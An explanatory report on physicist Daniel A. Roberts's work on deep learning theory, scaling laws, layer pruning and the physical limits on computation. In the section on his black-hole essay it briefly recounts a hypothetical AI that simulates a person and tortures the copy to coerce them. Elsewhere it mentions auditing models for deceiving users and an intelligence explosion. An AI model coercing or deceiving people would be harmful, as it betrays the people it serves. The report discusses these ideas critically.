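# Daniel A. Roberts on deep learning theory, scaling laws and AI progress

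## Who is Daniel A. Roberts, and what does a reader need to know first?

Daniel A. Roberts is a theoretical physicist who works on artificial intelligence at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. With the physicist Sho Yaida he wrote *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, a textbook that applies the methods of physics to neural networks, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and most other current AI. In essays, talks and interviews since 2021, he has repeatedly asked whether researchers can explain these networks from first principles, as physicists explain a gas from its molecules. He has also asked whether anyone can predict how much the networks will improve with more computing power, and when that improvement should end. Since joining OpenAI in 2024, he has also spoken at length about reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries things and gets a reward for good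 results. He has said little in public about regulation or about alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

### From black holes to OpenAI

Roberts studied physics and engineering at Duke University, where he did research on invisibility cloaks, and went to England on a Marshall Scholarship in 2009. He then earned a doctorate in theoretical physics at MIT and held a research post at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. In those years he studied black holes, particularly what happens to the information in anything that falls into one. A black hole scrambles that information very quickly without destroying it. Roberts studied this scrambling using ideas from chaos theory and quantum computing. He also studied how fast a black hole builds up computational complexity, roughly the number of elementary steps a computer would need to reproduce its state. He recalled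 in *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, an essay from his time at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, that he "liked to imagine black holes as computers".

Roberts first studied AI as an undergraduate, but the course dealt mostly with hand-written rules of the form "if this happens, do that", and he dismissed the subject, he explained on Sequoia Capital's podcast *OpenAI Researcher Dan Roberts on What Physics Can Teach Us About AI* (2024). A year or two later, in England, he came across machine learning, in which a programmer writes a flexible algorithm that adapts to examples. This approach fitted a framework he already understood as a scientist.

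In 2012 Roberts co-founded Diffeo, a start-up whose writing tools recommended new material to people as they worked on a document, and became its chief technology officer. The Hertz Foundation, which helped fund his doctorate, reports in its profile *Dan Roberts, PhD* that he sometimes used reinforcement learning to train a poker-playing program, years before reinforcement learning became his job. After Princeton he worked as a research scientist at Facebook AI Research in New York. Salesforce, a business software company, bought Diffeo in 2019 and made him a principal researcher, and he also held a visiting post at MIT from 2020. He then spent a year or more as an AI Fellow at Sequoia, where he tried and failed to start another company.

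Roberts had worked in industry for years before he joined OpenAI in 2024, and he wrote his best-known theoretical work while employed at Salesforce. But the move to OpenAI matters most because it changed what he could see and what he could say. On the podcast, days before he left Sequoia, he noted that the sizes of the leading models were mostly secret outside Meta, and said of his new job, "I have no idea what I'll be working on". He was going because he thought that progress would need new ideas as well as larger machines, and that such ideas would have great leverage at OpenAI.

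He started at OpenAI in May 2024, according to *Daniel A. Roberts*, his entry in The Org's directory of company staff. By the time the podcast came out, he had become a core contributor to o1, the first model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. He went on to lead the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning team (the directory lists him as co-lead) and now leads a group called Frontiers. His position at OpenAI makes it harder to learn what he thinks. In a 2025 talk, reproduced at length in Roger's Note's independent Chinese translation, *九年內實現AGI?* (2025), he joked that OpenAI's public relations staff had blacked out his slide on the company's plans. He wrote his earlier essays without that restriction, but he also knew much less about the largest models then.

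### His public statements and their dates

Seven statements hold most of what Roberts has said on these matters.

- 2021: Roberts (2021), in *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?*, called on theoretical physicists to study AI with the methods of their own field.
- 2021: *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* put that programme into practice. Roberts and Yaida based it on research with the mathematician Boris Hanin and released a free draft. Cambridge University Press published the printed book the following year.
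- 2022: a paper with Alexander Maloney and James Sully offered a mathematical account of scaling laws, the regular relations between a model's size and its performance.
- 2024, or shortly before: *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion* considered the economic, technical and physical limits on ever-larger AI systems.
- Spring 2024: he recorded the Sequoia podcast, which covers physics, scaling and the prospects for AI in mathematics and science.
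- May 2025: he spoke about reinforcement learning at AI Ascent, a conference that Sequoia runs.
- June 2026: he gave an interview to Matt Turck, an investor who hosts a podcast on AI, about longer reasoning and scientific discovery.

The black-hole essay is undated, but it cites the American defence budget for 2024, and Roberts and his hosts discuss the essay on the podcast, so he must have finished it by the spring of 2024.

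The podcast was apparently recorded in May 2024, five months before Sequoia released it on 22 October. Roberts says in it that this is probably his second-to-last day at Sequoia, and that AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the structures of biological molecules, "just came out". The title presents him as an OpenAI researcher, and the host mentions his work on o1 in an introduction she plainly added later. The recording date matters because he made his forecasts before joining OpenAI. The hosts ask him to look five months and five years ahead. The five months had passed by the time the podcast came out, and OpenAI had released o1 in the meantime. The five years end in the spring of 2029.

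All four written works are available in full, and Sequoia Capital publishes a complete transcript of the podcast. The 2025 talk, Sequoia Capital's *9 Years to AGI?* (2025), is harder to use because it went online as a video, on 8 May 2025, and the fullest written version is the Chinese translation. That version gives the names of OpenAI's models o1 and o3 as "01" and "03", which suggests that it was made from an automatic transcript. The translation is good enough for following the argument, and its central figure of nine years matches the English title, but any English sentence taken from it is a paraphrase of Roberts. The Turck interview is also a recording, and summaries of it are likewise paraphrases.

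### Neurons, layers and loss

A neural network is made of many small units called artificial neurons, each of which does simple arithmetic. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and one more number (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed function. A common choice of function turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With that function, a neuron that receives 2 and 3, with weights 0.5 and −1 and a bias of 1, gets a total of 1 − 3 + 1 = −1 and outputs 0. If only the second weight changes, from −1 to 1, the total becomes 5 and the neuron outputs 5.

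A layer is a group of neurons that receive the same inputs, and its outputs become the inputs to the next layer. The width of a network, n, is the number of neurons in each layer, and its depth, L, is the number of layers. In the simplest design, every neuron receives every output of the previous layer, so each layer needs n × n weights and the whole network needs about L × n². A network 1,000 neurons wide and 10 layers deep has about ten million weights. Researchers call the weights and biases together the parameters, and often write their number as N.

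The program that sets all this out is short. On the podcast Roberts compared the weights to the molecules of a gas, because the rules for each one are easy to write down, but there are an enormous number of them and nobody can tell how the whole will behave from a list of the parts. In his theoretical work, he tries to get from the rules for the parts to the behaviour of the whole.

A language model is a large network of this general kind that works on text. Roberts describes the steps in the black-hole essay. The software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The layers mix and re-weight those lists. The model then assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

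At first the weights are random, and so are the predictions. Training improves the predictions by reducing the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. If the model gave that token a probability of one half, the loss on it is about 0.69, and if it gave one tenth, the loss is about 2.3. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. The training program calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the loss, makes all those changes at once, and repeats the process on fresh text a very large number of times.

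Pretraining is this procedure on a vast collection of text, and it is the first stage in making a language model. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answer at every step. Roberts remarked on the podcast that a large language model is trained on trillions of tokens, while his toddler was already starting to speak in sentences after hearing far fewer. To check that a model has learned more than the specifics of its training text, researchers measure its loss on text they have held back, which is called the log-perplexity. A log-perplexity of 2.3 means that the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

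### The basic scaling law

When researchers train a series of models of increasing size, each on enough data, the loss falls in a regular way. The usual formula is

loss = E + A × N^(−α)

where N is the number of parameters and E, A and α are constants that researchers fit to their measurements. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove. Language is not fully predictable (a great many words can follow "my name is"), so even an ideal predictor would sometimes be surprised. What remains after subtracting E is the reducible loss, and it is proportional to N^(−α). This is a power law, and on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes the reducible loss makes a straight line sloping downwards. Similar laws hold for the amount of data and for the total computing power of a training run.

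The exponent α determines how much the loss falls as a model grows. If α is 0.3, multiplying N by ten multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.3), which is almost exactly one half. Suppose, for illustration, that E is 1.0 and a model with one billion parameters has a loss of 1.8, so that 0.8 of it is reducible. A model with ten billion parameters then has a loss of 1.4, one with a hundred billion has 1.2, and one with a trillion has 1.1. The loss keeps falling under this formula, but each step requires a model ten times larger and brings half the improvement of the previous step, so a developer can run out of money while a larger model would still reduce the loss.

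Such a law is useful because developers can fit it to small, cheap models and predict a large model's loss before paying to train it. OpenAI did this for GPT-4, and Roberts showed the chart in his 2025 talk as an example of what a science of scaling can do. The law predicts only the loss, though, and Roberts said in 2024 that it is hard to translate a loss into actual capabilities. A drop from 1.4 to 1.2, for example, doesn't show whether the new model can prove a theorem.

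### Reinforcement learning and test-time compute

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text as the people who wrote it would have. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights so that successful attempts become more likely. Scoring is simplest when a computer can check the answer. The RLHF Book is a textbook on this kind of training, and an accompanying lecture, *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, gives two small examples. In one, the model must add up all primes below 20 and gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is 77. In the other, it must write a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number and gets the reward if the code passes its tests, one of which checks that the tenth number is 55.

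The two kinds of training differ in how much a model learns from each piece of work. Pretraining corrects the model at every token, while in a task like the prime sum, the model may write pages of working and receive only a single number at the end, which doesn't show which steps were good. But the reward doesn't require a human to have written down the solution, and the model can in principle find methods that were not in its training text.

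Both kinds of training use computing power before anyone asks the finished model a question. Test-time compute is the power the model uses afterwards to work through a particular question before answering. Roberts explained the idea on the podcast through games. A player in a difficult position can move by intuition or work out what would follow from each move, and game-playing programs became much stronger once they did both. He expected the same approach to suit some parts of mathematics, since a proof also advances by something like moves and it is clear when it has succeeded. A language model does this by writing out a long chain of working, trying an approach, checking it and going back. The developer pays for training once but pays for test-time compute on every question.

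OpenAI's results for o1 showed that accuracy on mathematics problems rose with more reinforcement learning during training and with more time to think during the test. The basic scaling law, which has a single N, covers neither. Roberts told his audience in 2025 that these new directions required rethinking what it means to scale up computing power.

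## Can large neural networks be explained from first principles, and would that help to steer them?

Roberts bases his case for a theory of neural networks on the history of the steam engine. Engineers built the engines before thermodynamics gave them laws relating measurable quantities, such as the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. Physicists later derived those laws from the statistics of molecules. On the Sequoia Capital podcast, Roberts compared a network's weights to molecules, and what the network does, such as writing a poem or solving a maths problem, to pressure and temperature. He added that the ideal gas law is ideal "because it's wrong"; it is a toy model that physicists know how to correct. His own theory of networks also starts with an easy ideal case and then adds corrections.

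When the hosts asked whether networks are a hopeless black box, Roberts said his "contrarian position is that we can really understand these systems". He put himself at the extreme end of that view and expected the subject to turn from an art into a science. But he also said that the statistical averaging that makes a gas simple is not exactly what happens in a large language model. He claimed that the methods of physics will carry over, but not that anyone had finished applying them.

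The analogy has an obvious weakness, because swapping two molecules in a gas leaves the pressure unchanged, while swapping a trained network's weights at random stops it from working. Roberts and Yaida (2021) concede at the start of *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* that training tunes the components very finely, and that the network needs those particular tunings to produce anything useful. So there has to be some further reason to expect a simple description.

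### The argument from sparsity

Roberts's argument in his 2021 essay begins with the no-free-lunch theorem, which seems to rule out learning. It says that, averaged over all possible problems, no learning algorithm does better than any other. For example, there are 2^9 = 512 possible images of nine pixels that are each black or white, and 2^512 ways to sort those images into cats and non-cats. That is about 10^154, compared with about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. If every way of sorting is equally likely, a learner can infer nothing about the last image from the labels of the other 511. Learning works in practice because the problems people care about have structure. Cats share features such as whiskers and pointy ears, so a learner can use what it has seen of some cats to recognize others.

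Physicists face the same difficulty. If a system has N parts, such as N tiny magnets, and any group of parts can interact with its own strength, a theory of the system needs about 2^N numbers. That is roughly as many as there are experiments to perform, so the theory is only a look-up table and predicts nothing. Physicists avoid this by imposing restrictions that experiments support, each of which reduces how many numbers the theory needs.

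| Restriction | Numbers the theory needs | With 100 parts |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 2^N | about 10^30 |
| At most k parts interact at once (here 4) | about N^k / k! | about 4 million |
| Parts sit on a grid and affect only their neighbours (here in 3 dimensions) | N × 3 | about 300 |
| The interaction is the same everywhere | does not grow with N | one or a few |

The last row explains why a physicist can measure the electron's charge on Earth and use the result on the Moon. Roberts calls this property sparsity, meaning that a theory has far fewer parameters than there are experiments it describes.

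He then looks for sparsity in neural networks, and proposes describing a network by how its outputs on different inputs vary together when the starting weights are random, rather than by the weights themselves. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion parameters, which fill about 700 gigabytes, and someone who has all of them still can't say why the model gave a particular answer. For a dataset of D inputs, a completely general description of the outputs needs about 2^D numbers, or 10^30 for 100 inputs. If the layers are infinitely wide, about D² numbers are enough (10,000 for 100 inputs), even though the network then has infinitely many weights. The first correction for finite width raises this to about D⁴ (100 million for 100 inputs).

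The argument gives good reason to think that some structure exists, since networks do generalise. It is much weaker on where that structure lies, which could be in the network, the training procedure or the data. A theory of random weights mainly addresses the network.

### Infinite width and the first correction

The book turns the programme into calculations. Its starting point is a Taylor expansion, which writes the trained network as the untrained one plus a series of corrections:

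trained output = f + (change in weights) × f′ + ½ (change in weights)² × f″ + …

Here f is the network's output at its random starting weights, and f′ and f″ measure how that output responds to changes in the weights. In general the series never ends, each term is random because the starting weights are, and the change in the weights depends on every detail of training.

All three difficulties disappear when the width n goes to infinity with the depth L fixed. Each neuron then adds up infinitely many random signals, and the total follows a bell curve by the central limit theorem. Negligible changes to each weight are enough to change the output a great deal, so every term after f′ drops out. The training equations become linear, and Roberts and Yaida can solve them exactly.

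Networks in the infinite-width limit don't learn representations. In a good image classifier, early layers detect edges, and later layers combine them into fur, whiskers and faces. In the infinite-width limit, the hidden layers keep their initial random features, and training only adjusts how the output combines them. The solution is also the same for every learning algorithm, which contradicts experience with real networks.

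Roberts and Yaida therefore treat 1/n as a small number and calculate the first correction to the limit, which requires f and its first three derivatives. With this correction, neurons in the same layer influence each other's statistics, the choice of algorithm matters again, and the hidden features change during training. Physicists use the same technique, perturbation theory, for weakly interacting particles.

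The size of the correction depends on L/n, because each layer adds a deviation of about 1/n and these accumulate. The book's simplest example is a deep linear network, whose neurons only add up weighted inputs, without applying the fixed function that normally follows. The strength of the signal in a layer is the average of the squared totals across its neurons. The first task is to scale the random weights so that the average strength stays constant from layer to layer. The book calls this setting criticality. If the average strength grows by 10% per layer, it is nearly 14,000 times larger after 100 layers, and if it shrinks by 10% per layer, almost nothing is left.

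Even at criticality, signal strength varies from one random network to another. In layer ℓ, its variance divided by the square of its average is approximately 2ℓ/n, where n is the number of neurons per layer. With 1,000 neurons per layer, this ratio is 0.02 in the tenth layer, so the signal strength typically differs from its average by about 14% (the square root of 0.02). For this simple network, the book's formulas also give the exact ratio, (1 + 2/n)^ℓ − 1, which shows where the approximation fails.

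| Layer (width 1,000) | ℓ/n | First correction | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.221 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 6.37 |

The approximation is excellent in the first row, about 10% too low in the second and useless in the third, where the signal dies out from some random starts and explodes from others. With layers widened to 10,000 neurons, the approximation would be as accurate at the hundredth layer as it is in the first row. This is why Roberts and Yaida say that a network has to be deep relative to its width to learn representations, but not so deep that chance dominates. They find the same growth with depth for networks with realistic functions, though the constants differ.

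Unusually, the book prints its derivations in full but almost none of its experimental checks, which makes its evidence harder to weigh. Roberts and Yaida kept the checks in their own notebooks, reasoning that anyone can easily repeat them.

### A different route to infinity

Whether a network loses representation learning at infinite width depends on how its weights are scaled, though both the essay and the book treat the loss as a consequence of infinite width itself. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) explain the alternative in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, a survey by fourteen researchers. In the conventional limit, the weights of the final layer shrink in proportion to 1/√n as the network's width n grows. If they shrink as 1/n instead, the output starts at practically zero, and the other weights have to move much further to compensate. The hidden features then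 change during training, however wide the network is. Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked this out for networks of any depth in a preprint of November 2020, before the book appeared, and Simon and colleagues report that theorists now widely accept it.

Yaida replied in 2022 with *Meta-Principled Family of Hyperparameter Scaling Strategies*. He constructed a continuous family of scalings, with the book's choice at one end and Yang and Hu's at the other, and calculated for each one how depth should grow with width if the network is to keep learning representations. He treats the various infinite-width limits as special cases of a single theory of finite networks. This is a fair defence of the method, but the unqualified statement that infinitely wide networks cannot learn representations is still true only with the book's scaling.

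The disagreement affects how one sees the role of finite width. Simon and colleagues describe a common belief among theorists, which they call the Discretization Hypothesis, that a real network roughly approximates an infinite one, as a weather model's grid approximates the continuous atmosphere. On this view, finite size saves money but usually makes the results worse. In the book, finite width supplies something the infinite-width limit lacks. The two positions are compatible if Yang and Hu's scaling can also supply it. Simon and colleagues say that the hypothesis would be refuted only if finite size had a general benefit that could not be obtained any other way. Nobody has yet stated the hypothesis precisely or proved it.

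Yang and Hu's approach has also produced the best-known practical result in the field. Tuning a large model's settings by trial and error at full scale takes far too much computation. One such setting is the learning rate, the size of each training step. With the standard scaling, the best learning rate falls as a model gets wider, but with Yang and Hu's it stays nearly constant, so engineers can tune a small model and copy the setting to a large one. Simon said in an interview that developers used this technique a lot around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Imbue, an AI company that supports his research, published the interview with the survey.

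### How much of this applies to transformers?

The book deals mainly with networks simpler than the transformers used as language models. Transformers have attention layers, which combine information from different positions in a text, and residual connections, which add each layer's result to a running total instead of replacing the total. Roberts and Yaida say they chose simpler networks for teaching, not because of any technical obstacle, and an appendix shows that residual connections let a network be deeper for its width before the theory fails. GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, a depth-to-width ratio of about 0.008, so by that measure it is well within the range where the first correction should work.

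The ratio is only one condition. In 2023 Emily Dinan, Yaida and Susan Zhang extended the approach to transformers in *Effective Theory of Transformers at Initialization*. They derived how to scale the starting weights and training settings, and tested the results on image and language models. Their analysis covers a transformer before it has learned anything. Simon and colleagues list many solvable models that each capture part of the learning process, but say that no unified framework has emerged. They also note that very deep residual networks have at least two limits, and that nobody yet knows which is more important. The theory therefore helps engineers start training a transformer well, but they can't yet use it to derive what the model will learn.

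Roberts has also studied depth experimentally. In 2024 he, Andrey Gromov and three other colleagues published *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, a study of how many layers can be removed from a trained language model. They tested open models from the Llama 2, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families, with between 2.7 and 70 billion parameters. For each model they compared the internal signal entering a block of consecutive layers with the signal leaving it, found the block that changed the signal least, and removed that block. They then "healed" the model with a small amount of further training, which could be done on a single graphics processor.

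As layers were removed, the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, stayed almost flat and then dropped suddenly to the level of guessing. The drop came after the removal of about 20% of the layers in the Qwen models, 25% in Phi-2, 35% in Mistral 7B, and 45% to 55% in the Llama 2 family. In the healed models, the loss on ordinary text rose smoothly, with no jump where the exam scores collapsed. Gromov, Roberts and their colleagues suggested that either pretraining fails to make good use of the deeper layers or the shallow layers hold most of the knowledge.

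Work from 2025 supports the first reading, but the result depends on how models are tested. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Róbert Csordás, Christopher Manning and Christopher Potts found that layers in the second half of a model contribute much less than those in the first. They found no sign that deeper models use the extra layers to combine more intermediate results, and concluded that these models spread the same kind of computation over more steps. In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Wenfang Sun and colleagues trace the problem to the way most transformers rescale their signals, which leaves the deepest layers contributing almost nothing, and propose a simple correction. But in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Xinyuan Song and colleagues showed that models can lose most of their layers if they only have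 to rank given answers, but need the middle and deep ones to write out their reasoning. An exam like MMLU is therefore a poor guide to how much depth contributes to a model that reasons at length.

The pruning experiment shows a large regularity in trained models that few people had expected. *The Curse of Depth* explains it with the same kind of reasoning the book uses, about how signals grow from layer to layer. The experiment doesn't test the book's formulas, which concern averages over random networks.

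### Learning mechanics and its critics

By 2026 more researchers shared Roberts's position. Simon and colleagues argue that a theory of deep learning, which they call learning mechanics, is emerging. They want it to start from the equations of training and predict average quantities such as the loss, leaving out most of the detail. Like Roberts, they stress that nothing in a network is hidden. An experimenter can record every weight at every step, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain, so the obstacle is complexity. They cite the book among works on finite-size corrections, which they treat as one line of research among many. Roberts returned to the comparison with physics in 2026, when he spoke to Turck about a thermodynamics of AI.

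The case for optimism rests on successes such as the transfer of learning rates, and on regularities that hold across very different networks. The reviewer in *Quick Paper Review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that there will be some theory but doubts that it will be broad or useful. The reviewer says that most of the research explains facts experimenters already knew, and that deep learning engineers have not found it useful for language models. The reviewer grants that the transfer of learning rates is an exception, but adds that engineers could have found it by experiment or with a very simple model. Simon's remark about GPT-4 and GPT-5 concerns this exception, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to.

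A commenter on the review suggested instead that if such sophisticated mathematics has so little to offer the largest models, the complexity may lie in the data, and theorists should study that. The commenter cited the no-free-lunch theorem, as Roberts had five years earlier, to argue that a model can generalise only if its training data and its new task share some structure. The reviewer replied that the theorem also implies that the learner needs the right biases, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of data. Roberts had already allowed for both points in his essay, but the book covers the learner in far more depth than the data.

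One writer in the discussion of *The Paper That Killed Deep Learning Theory*, a post on the Alignment Forum, is harsher, arguing that learning mechanics has lowered its ambitions so far that it is no longer interesting. The writer wants more research into theory, but expects an account of large parts of deep learning to bring a new insight on the scale of relativity. That is a very high bar, given that thermodynamics improved steam engines long before anyone could derive it from molecules.

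### Understanding a model and steering it

Roberts has made strong claims about understanding large neural networks, saying that science can explain how they work and that physics supplies suitable methods. He has made very few claims about steering them. The practical benefits he and Yaida describe concern training: how to scale the starting weights, how deep to make a network for its width, and how to choose settings that keep working when the network grows. These methods let an engineer control whether training succeeds, but they don't determine whether the finished model is honest or follows instructions.

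Roberts and Yaida are deliberately vague about wider benefits in their book's preface. They write that they dream of "more [redacted] AI models", and the redaction is their own joke, so the line can't be quoted as a promise of safer models. The 2021 essay comes closest to discussing safety in a footnote, which suggests that people who assess the existential risk from AI should consider the physical limits on computation, because an agent with unlimited computing power would have to live in a universe very unlike this one. The footnote is about what an AI system could do and offers no method of controlling one.

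Simon and colleagues go further than he does and list safety among the reasons to want a theory. They argue that governments will find it hard to regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly. They also hope to give a firmer foundation to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to trace which internal parts of a network carry out which computations. In the Imbue interview, Kunin compared the problem to building a bridge. An engineer designs the bridge itself and can work out when it will fall, whereas an AI developer designs only the process that produces the model.

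The *Quick Paper Review* objection is strongest here. Learning mechanics doesn't aim to discover which algorithm a particular network has learned, so it can't be used to audit one. The book has the same limit because it describes the distribution of networks that a training recipe produces. A developer who wants to know whether one model is deceiving its users has to examine that model. A statistical theory could still help if the tendency to deceive depends on a few large-scale quantities that developers can measure and adjust, as an engineer adjusts the pressure in a boiler without tracking individual molecules. Nobody has yet identified such quantities for honesty or obedience, and Roberts has not claimed that they exist.

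## Why do scaling laws hold, and when should they stop?

The loss is the kind of large-scale quantity Roberts is looking for, and it obeys a simple law. Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) tried to derive this law in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, using an artificial learning problem simple enough to solve mathematically. Their model reproduces the curves measured in language models, explains why the loss falls as a power law, and predicts where the law must fail.

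### A pattern in the data

A colour photograph of 32 × 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers. Many of these numbers vary together because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness. Statisticians can instead describe the photographs by combinations of pixels that vary separately, such as overall brightness or the contrast between top and bottom. They then rank these combinations by how much each varies from photograph to photograph. The ranked list of variances is the spectrum of the data.

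Maloney and colleagues calculated the spectrum of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and of Wikipedia articles with each token turned into 768 numbers. In both, from about the tenth pattern onwards, the variance of pattern number i was roughly proportional to 1/i^(1+α), where α is a positive constant. If α is 0.3, the hundredth pattern has about a twentieth of the variance of the tenth, and the thousandth has about a twentieth of the variance of the hundredth. These spectra have no cut-off after which the remaining patterns can be discarded as noise, as analysts often do when a few patterns hold nearly all the variance. There is therefore always another pattern to learn, with a little less variance than the one before.

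If a model has captured the N largest patterns, the variances of the patterns it has missed add up to about N^(−α)/α. Its error therefore falls in proportion to N^(−α) as N grows, which is a scaling law whose exponent depends only on the data.

The network is still needed, because a large model needs far more features than the raw input has numbers. Maloney and colleagues first tried to create extra features from the photographs by taking random weighted sums of the pixels, but this added nothing, since each new sum repeated information in the old ones. When they also set the negative sums to zero, as a layer of artificial neurons does, the power law continued to much higher pattern numbers. They described this as "power-law in, power-law out". They found no scaling law with data that had no structure.

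On the podcast in 2024, Roberts suggested, with a "maybe", that scaling laws come from the underlying data and from having a lot of it, as long as the architecture "isn't sick in some way". His own paper supports this but also shows that architecture can affect the exponent α, which fell slightly when the photographs passed through the layer of neurons. Even a small drop in α can mean that a much larger model is needed. If α drops from 0.3 to 0.25, halving the reducible loss takes a model sixteen times larger instead of ten.

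### Parameters, examples and hidden features

In the solvable model, each example consists of M hidden numbers, the latent features, whose variances follow the power law. The correct answer for each example is a fixed weighted sum of these features. The learner receives only N random mixtures of the features for each of T training examples, and fits one parameter to each mixture by linear regression. Maloney and colleagues calculated the learner's average error on new examples, using diagrams that physicists developed for particle theory.

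They also added a penalty on large parameters, which stops the learner from fitting accidents in its training examples. With the penalty at its best value, a short formula closely matched their simulations:

loss = L₀ × [(1/N + 1/T)^α − (1/M)^α]

L₀ is a constant, and the formula applies while N and T are both smaller than M. If M is very large, the last term is negligible and the loss depends on the sum 1/N + 1/T. The smaller of N and T contributes the larger term, so the scarcer resource limits performance. The table shows this effect for α = 0.3, starting from a million parameters and a million examples.

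| Change | Loss compared with the start |
|---|---|
| Ten times the parameters | 84% |
| Unlimited parameters | 81% |
| Ten times the parameters and ten times the examples | 50% |

Parameters and examples play identical roles in the formula, so it is best to increase both at the same rate. OpenAI's first large study of scaling, in 2020, measured different exponents for the two, but DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022, which trained models for longer and on more text, found equal ones. The solvable model agrees with Chinchilla, though Maloney and colleagues warn that a result about linear regression may not carry over to networks that learn their own features. Without the penalty, equal growth would lead to very large errors in their model. When the number of parameters N is below the number of examples T, the error contains a factor 1/(1 − N/T), which is already 10 when N is 90% of T.

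The number of latent features, M, determines where the law ends. Once N reaches M, extra parameters have no new features to capture, and neither do extra examples once T reaches M. In 2022 nobody had seen this in a language model, so Maloney and colleagues proposed fitting their formula to larger models to measure M for human language.

That would be difficult, because (1/M)^α is a constant. In the artificial problem, the lowest possible loss is known to be zero, so the departure from a plain power law shows early. With unlimited examples and α = 0.3, the loss is already half the plain prediction when N is a tenth of M. In real language, the lowest possible loss, E, is unknown, and a developer fitting a curve would absorb the constant into the estimate of E. If the formula is right, the curve would fit past models well until N reached M, and then the loss would stop falling, above the floor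 that the fit had predicted.

### What later theory added

The solvable model leaves out training time. Maloney and colleagues solve directly for the best possible parameters, as if computing power were unlimited, so they can compare parameters with examples but can't say how best to allocate a fixed amount of computation. *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression* (2026) studies training in the same kind of model. Maloney and colleagues also assume a long power law in the latent features, whereas a real network has to produce one from its inputs. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) addresses that step by analyzing mathematically how the power law passes through random mixing and a nonlinear function.

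A larger omission is representation learning, since the learner's features are random and never change. Maloney and colleagues thought that feature learning was probably not essential to scaling laws, because their model reproduced the familiar curves without it. Blake Bordelon, Alexander Atanasov and Cengiz Pehlevan qualified this in their 2025 conference paper, *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*. In their model, feature learning left the exponents unchanged on easier tasks, but on very hard tasks it roughly doubled the exponent that relates loss to training time. A power law can therefore arise without feature learning, but its exponent, which determines how much more training a given improvement takes, can depend on it.

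This theory doesn't explain why photographs and language have power-law spectra, and nobody has measured M for language. So the theory can't yet predict a date or a model size at which scaling should stop.

### From the price of GPUs to a black hole

In *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, Roberts considered how the limits of hardware could end scaling. He criticized arguments about AI risk that grant a future system unlimited computing power and then count anything logically possible as a threat. In one of his examples, an AI simulates a person so exactly that the person can't tell whether they are the original or the copy, and then tortures the copy to get its way. This is logically possible, but the simulation has to run on a physical machine, so Roberts asked how large a machine anyone could build.

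Money is the nearest limit. Roberts estimated that a computer able to train the best models of the time cost about $100 million. If each generation costs ten times more than the last, the largest technology companies could pay for the $10 billion machine, but the next would cost $100 billion, and only about 150 companies were worth more than that. He estimated that the United States could spend at most $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the world's yearly output was about $100 trillion. He concluded that two or three more generations were possible without government money, reaching what he labelled GPT-6 or GPT-7, and five if all of humanity paid.

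Scaling also faces engineering limits. Roberts reported that silicon transistors can shrink by only another factor of four before heat causes errors. A million servers, each with eight GPUs (the chips that train AI models), would draw as much power as New York City does at its summer peak. Signals also take longer to cross a larger data centre, however good the cables are.

The last limit is gravity. The mass of a collection of servers grows faster than its radius, so at about 10^37 GPUs it would collapse into a black hole. GPT-4 needed about 10^4 GPUs. Roberts gives the weight of an eight-GPU server as 130 kilograms, so the mass of the Earth would make only about 4 × 10^23 GPUs, and reaching his limit would take more than twenty trillion Earths.

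On the podcast, Roberts used the same estimate to ask "What is the final GPT?" and answered that the economic limit would probably come first. His argument that it comes first is convincing, but his count of generations is less convincing. The count depends on each new number in a model's name meaning a tenfold rise in cost, which may not hold, so OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra in 2026 is not evidence that the money is about to run out. The count also depends on the world's output staying fixed, but a sufficiently useful AI would enlarge the economy that pays for its successor.

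### Does so distant a limit bear on risk?

Roberts thinks the physical limits probably don't matter in practice if AI is a new technology, even an extremely powerful one. They matter to people who imagine AI as an infinitely powerful god. He wanted to rule out only that extreme, and he called the remaining outcomes no less crucial.

The essay refutes the assumption of unlimited computation, but few serious worries depend on that assumption. A system moderately more capable than people could do great harm, and the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, shows that physics allows human-level reasoning in a very small machine. Roberts made a similar point when he noted that people do science without GPUs. The risk depends on whether dangerous abilities need more computing power than anyone can build, and he left that open. He wrote that he didn't know whether physics allows an AI to make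 artificial life or simulate its victims, and that someone should do the calculation.

Better software poses a harder challenge to the essay. Roberts describes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems, and says, "This cycle will stop." But the cycle might go a long way on existing hardware before it stops, if each generation of AI finds ways to get more out of the same chips. His economic limit would then apply only weakly, because nobody would have to buy a machine ten times larger.

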